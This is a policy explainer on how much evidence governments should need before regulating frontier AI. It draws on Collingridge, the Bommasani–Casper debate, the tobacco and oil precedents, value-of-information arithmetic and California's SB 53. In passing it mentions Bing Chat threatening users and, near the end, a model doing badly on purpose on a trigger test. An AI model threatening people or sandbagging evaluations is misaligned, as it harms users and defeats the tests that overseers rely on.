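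American states have less money than national governments but sometimes more legal power over developers. California and New York would each benefit from three or four people who have run evaluations and can interpret what companies file. If their laws allowed it, the two states could compare filings and notice when a company had described the same model differently to each. A state that doesn't require filings could still test the products its own agencies want to buy and share the results with other states.

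Ten small countries could pay for the limited centre in IFP's estimate by contributing $2.6 million each. They would also have a better chance of getting early access to models together, since a developer might ignore one small market but not all ten. They would have to agree on which tests to run first and what would happen if the host government tried to block a report. A mistake in a shared test would mislead all ten, so each country should keep a few experts of its own who can repeat some of the tests and explain the results to the people who have to act on them.

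## How much evidence should a government wait for before it acts on AI?

A government needs far less evidence to make AI companies report what they know than to ban a model. How long it should wait depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. Governments faced this question before AI, and researchers and politicians argued about it in 2024 and 2025 while California was deciding how to regulate frontier models.

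### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a government can easily steer a technology while it is new but doesn't yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in the technology and people rely on it, so changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He advised decision makers to prefer choices they could easily correct later.

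*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the internet as an example. Its designers built it for a small community of users who trusted one another. Researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s, and in 1988 a student's program spread out of his control to between 5% and 10% of connected machines within a day. A court convicted the student, but the weaknesses remained as the network grew into a commercial system with far more users and owners.

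Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

Some changes in AI would also be much harder to reverse than others. *The Closing Window* classes companies' growing influence over AI policy as reversible, but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost irreversible. A developer may need 10,000 or more specialised chips to train such a model, but anyone with a copy could run it on a few, so a government could never be sure that it had found every copy. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI, but one can accept the point about copies without supporting a halt.

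### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, and 16 others argued in a 2024 article that science should inform AI policy. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which adds that policy should help to produce the evidence it needs. In early 2025, researchers had clear evidence that people used AI for scams and fake sexual images. They had much less evidence about AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks or loss of control, and experts' predictions of large-scale harm ranged from a few months away to decades. (The evidence on hacking has since become much stronger.)

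A rule against the wrong danger wastes effort, so Bommasani and colleagues want officials to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. Governments can start learning more about marginal risk right away by requiring disclosure, protecting outside researchers and collecting incident reports. But according to the 2024 article, any "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks behind it.

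In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that requiring a high standard of evidence favours delay, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and there is no record of a new kind of disaster before it first happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

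Companies have a reason not to write dangers down, since opposing lawyers can use the documents in court. Some evidence may therefore never exist unless the law makes companies produce it. If legislators wait for this evidence before they pass such a law, they leave the decision to the companies that would have to produce it.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to pass process rules sooner.

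How to treat a severe danger when the evidence is only partial remains in dispute. Bommasani and colleagues have a good answer to the Challenger example, because they count simulations, experiments and expert reasoning as evidence, so officials wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. Casper and colleagues have more trouble with the objection that evidence can be biased in both directions. A company may exaggerate a model's power to advertise it, and a researcher may attract funding with an alarming result. Knowing that the evidence is biased also isn't enough for a legislator to work out which restriction would be effective. Casper and colleagues can reply that process rules such as registration don't presume that any particular danger is real.

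Others, such as Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, want governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks. People who take this view worry that early rules will write today's guesses into law. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses the amount of computing used in training as its main sign of a powerful model. But developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing, and they increasingly improve results by using more of it when a model answers a question. The law's threshold therefore becomes a worse guide to what a model can do.

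Early rules can also burden small firms more than large ones. If complying costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. A large developer might welcome a rule that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

Legislators can reduce both problems by exempting small firms and making thresholds easy to change. The AI Act lets regulators consider other signs, such as test results and the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model that the thresholds miss. A badly chosen threshold also does little harm if companies that cross it only have to register. But exempting small firms could exempt influential models, because a company with few staff can build one, as DeepSeek did. Early design choices can also become just as hard to change when governments make no rules, as the internet's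 history shows.

### How tobacco and oil companies shaped the evidence

Casper and colleagues fear delay partly because other industries have used scientific uncertainty to put off government action. By the mid-1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one by the American Cancer Society had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. One executive explained that "doubt is our product", and in public the companies emphasised uncertainty and supported organisations that would call for more studies.

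When the federal government first required a warning on cigarette packets, in 1966, tobacco companies lobbied for a single mild line. They also fought a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones, and weak federal rules then overrode stronger state ones. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

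Oil companies did something similar. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 a Stanford engineer warned the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that played down the risk and promoted more use of fossil fuels.

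The comparison between tobacco and AI fails in several ways. Independent scientists had strong evidence about smoking long before governments acted on it, but nobody yet has evidence that strong for some of the worst feared effects of AI, such as loss of control. Some AI companies have also publicised dangers in their own products. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking in the model's November 2026 system card, and Anthropic supported California's SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the tobacco and oil companies' motives to AI developers. A long delay in AI could also hold back new medicines or better defences against hackers, whereas delaying the sale of cigarettes would have done the public little harm.

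Casper and colleagues also print unlabelled statements about tobacco, climate and AI side by side and invite readers to guess the subject of each. The statements are strikingly similar, but this proves little, because an honest sceptic would use much the same words about a danger that later turned out to be small. As with tobacco and oil, someone independent needs to see the AI companies' research, however honest those companies are.

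### Matching the evidence to the measure

Different measures on AI need different amounts of evidence, because they have different drawbacks if the danger proves to be small. Yet governments often debate whether there is enough evidence to "regulate AI", as if that were a single decision.

| Measure | Example | Cost if the danger proves small | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Developers register frontier models and report incidents | Paperwork and officials' time | A plausible way for the technology to do serious harm |
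| Requiring tests | Outside experts evaluate a model before its release | Fees and some delay | Signs that models are approaching a dangerous ability, and a test that can detect it |
| Restricting a use | AI agents may not run a water plant unsupervised | Lost benefits in one field | Good reason to think that this use is harmful and that the restriction would help |
| Stopping a model | Officials block a release | Loss of all the model's benefits, perhaps to a foreign rival's gain | Strong evidence about that model, or a smaller chance of an enormous and irreversible harm |

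The last column is based on a simple rule. A measure that costs C and would prevent damage of H is worth taking when the probability of the damage is greater than C divided by H. A reporting duty that costs $10 million and would help prevent $10 billion of damage is worth taking if that probability is above 0.1%. For a ban that costs $5 billion and would prevent the same damage, the probability must be above 50%.

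Another advantage of gathering information under great uncertainty is that it is useful whichever side turns out to be right. If incident reports show little harm after three years, companies will have a much better argument for lighter rules. Developers worry that the information will lead to stricter rules instead. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

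"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection. By its count, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI risks. California and New York have since passed laws that cover several of the others.

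Even requiring companies to report information costs governments money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that compulsory reporting of cyber incidents will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. Reporting by frontier AI developers would involve far fewer organisations, but officials would still have to read and investigate the reports. Reporting also can't prevent harm that happens before the reports arrive.

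### What is a better assessment worth?

In economics, the "value of information" is the amount a decision maker gains by learning something before choosing. A small example with invented numbers shows how to calculate it.

Suppose a government is considering a two-year restriction on an AI service that helps to run water plants. Officials think there is a 20% chance that the service is dangerous. If it is dangerous and unrestricted, it will cause $1 billion of damage, spread evenly over the two years. The restriction would prevent all the damage, but would cost $300 million in lost benefits whether or not the service was dangerous.

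Without further evidence, the government should not restrict the service, because the expected damage of $200 million (20% of $1 billion) is less than the $300 million cost of the restriction. The restriction would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 30%. Either choice could still be wrong. Restricting a safe service would waste $300 million, while failing to restrict a dangerous one would cost $700 million more than restricting it.

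If a perfect assessment could immediately show whether the service was dangerous, the government would restrict it only if it was. The expected cost would fall to $60 million (20% of $300 million). The assessment would save $140 million on average, so the government should never pay more than that to answer this question.

Real assessments are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous services and 10% of safe ones. The government would then get an alarm 24% of the time, and two-thirds of the alarms would be correct, which is enough to justify the restriction. The expected cost would be $112 million: $72 million for restrictions and $40 million for dangers the assessment missed. The government should therefore pay at most $88 million for this assessment, the difference between $112 million and the original $200 million.

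Waiting reduces that figure. If the assessment takes six months while the service keeps running, a quarter of the two years passes before anyone can use the result. The assessment is then worth $66 million, so each month of delay costs about $3.7 million.

The calculation changes if the government is deciding whether to let a company release a model for anyone to download. A result that comes after the release is worthless, because nobody can recall the copies. The government could instead hold back the release for six months while it assesses the model, which would cost $75 million in lost benefits. With the same odds as before, later restrictions would add $54 million and missed dangers $30 million, for a total of $159 million. That is $41 million less than allowing the release at once would cost, so the hold is worthwhile if the assessment costs less than that.

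An assessment isn't worth paying for if no result would change the government's decision. If the chance of danger were 1% instead of 20%, an alarm would raise it only to about 7%. The restriction is justified only at 30%, so the government would decide against it whatever the assessment found.

The starting probability is the least reliable number in any real calculation of this kind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from very advanced AI because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction. But a government can't avoid the question by declining to guess, because if it leaves the water service alone, it is acting as if the chance of danger were below 30%. It can at least ask whether the experts it trusts would all put the chance on the same side of 30%. If they would, it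 can decide now. If they wouldn't, it is worth paying to find out which side is right.

### California's working group

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted a solution informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of a later bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He then asked three academic leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and issued the California report in June.

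The group rejected the idea that governments must observe a harm before acting on it. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The group endorsed no particular bill. It recommended that the state accept developers' expertise but check their claims, by requiring disclosure, encouraging outside evaluations, protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of incidents. It also wanted a legal safe harbour for independent researchers, since many companies' terms of service let them ban people who probe their models for flaws.

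In the opening findings of SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, the legislature credits the group with "sound principles" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The legislature adopted much of the group's advice on disclosure and incident reports, but much less of its advice on checking. In July the Assembly committee had added yearly independent audits, to begin in 2030 so that the new auditing profession had time to grow, but these were removed by September. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists other cuts, including whistleblower protection for contractors and public release of the risk assessments for models that companies use internally. Its summary of the bill includes no safe harbour for researchers.

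The committee said these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. It cited no new evidence that audits would fail or that the risks were smaller than the group had thought. The group had also cautioned against using company size to decide which developers to cover, but the legislature raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), the three leaders welcomed the law as a move towards the principles in their report. Newsom was less enthusiastic, and Americans for Responsible Innovation quote his remark that it "does a little, not enough". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* presents the law as a way to gather the information that later policy will need. That is a reasonable first step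 when the evidence is weak, but the law leaves most of the checking of companies' claims for later, even though the state had just spent months establishing why someone should check them.

### When does more study become an excuse?

California's study had a deadline, and a law followed three months after it. Other calls for evidence have no end point. The 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others set four milestones, including a classification of AI's risks and a plan that matches policies to different conditions. Casper and colleagues found these easy to agree with but too vague to tell when researchers had met them. They argue that an existing database of AI risks may already satisfy the first. They also report that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not list, although a general note was added later that some had other affiliations. Neither the vagueness nor the unlisted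 ties show bad faith, but an interested party could use an open-ended request for evidence to postpone a decision for years.

When someone asks for more research, legislators can ask which result would change that person's mind. If no result would, the research has no value for the decision, as in the 1% case above. Legislators can also ask who will pay for the research and when it will finish. A company that calls a danger unproven but refuses to let outsiders test its models has a particularly weak case for delay, because it is preventing the research it asks for.

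### Triggers agreed in advance

A legislature can also decide beforehand which finding will lead to which action. AI companies already make promises of this kind. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of which call for stronger safeguards if a model shows specific dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's framework required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025 the company warned that its next model might well need them. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards in place. It had no proof that the model was dangerous, but could not rule out that it needed them. A requirement worded this way gives the developer a reason to do more research, since only better evidence of safety can remove the need for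 the safeguards.

However, a company can rewrite its own framework, unlike a law. The US government already has its own trigger, the hacking threshold in Executive Order 14409. But the threshold is classified, so legislators can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

A good trigger relies on something outsiders can measure early enough to act on. Bommasani and colleagues warn against letting companies decide whether a rule covers them, which weakened an earlier AI rule in New York. A law might provide that if a model breaks into an approved test network in at least half of the government's attempts, its developer must have its safeguards independently tested before release. The duty would take effect automatically unless the legislature voted to suspend it. If no model reached the threshold within three years, the duty would expire, which should reassure people who fear that early mistakes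 will become permanent.

Such a trigger could still go wrong if a model did badly on purpose or the test became too easy within months, as several hacking tests did in 2026. The law could let a scientific panel add a model that the test had missed, and could require the testers to update the network every year. False alarms are a problem too, so the first trigger should lead only to more testing, and the government should need stronger results before it restricts a use or blocks a release. A future legislature could repeal any of this, but only by a public vote after the test results had come in.
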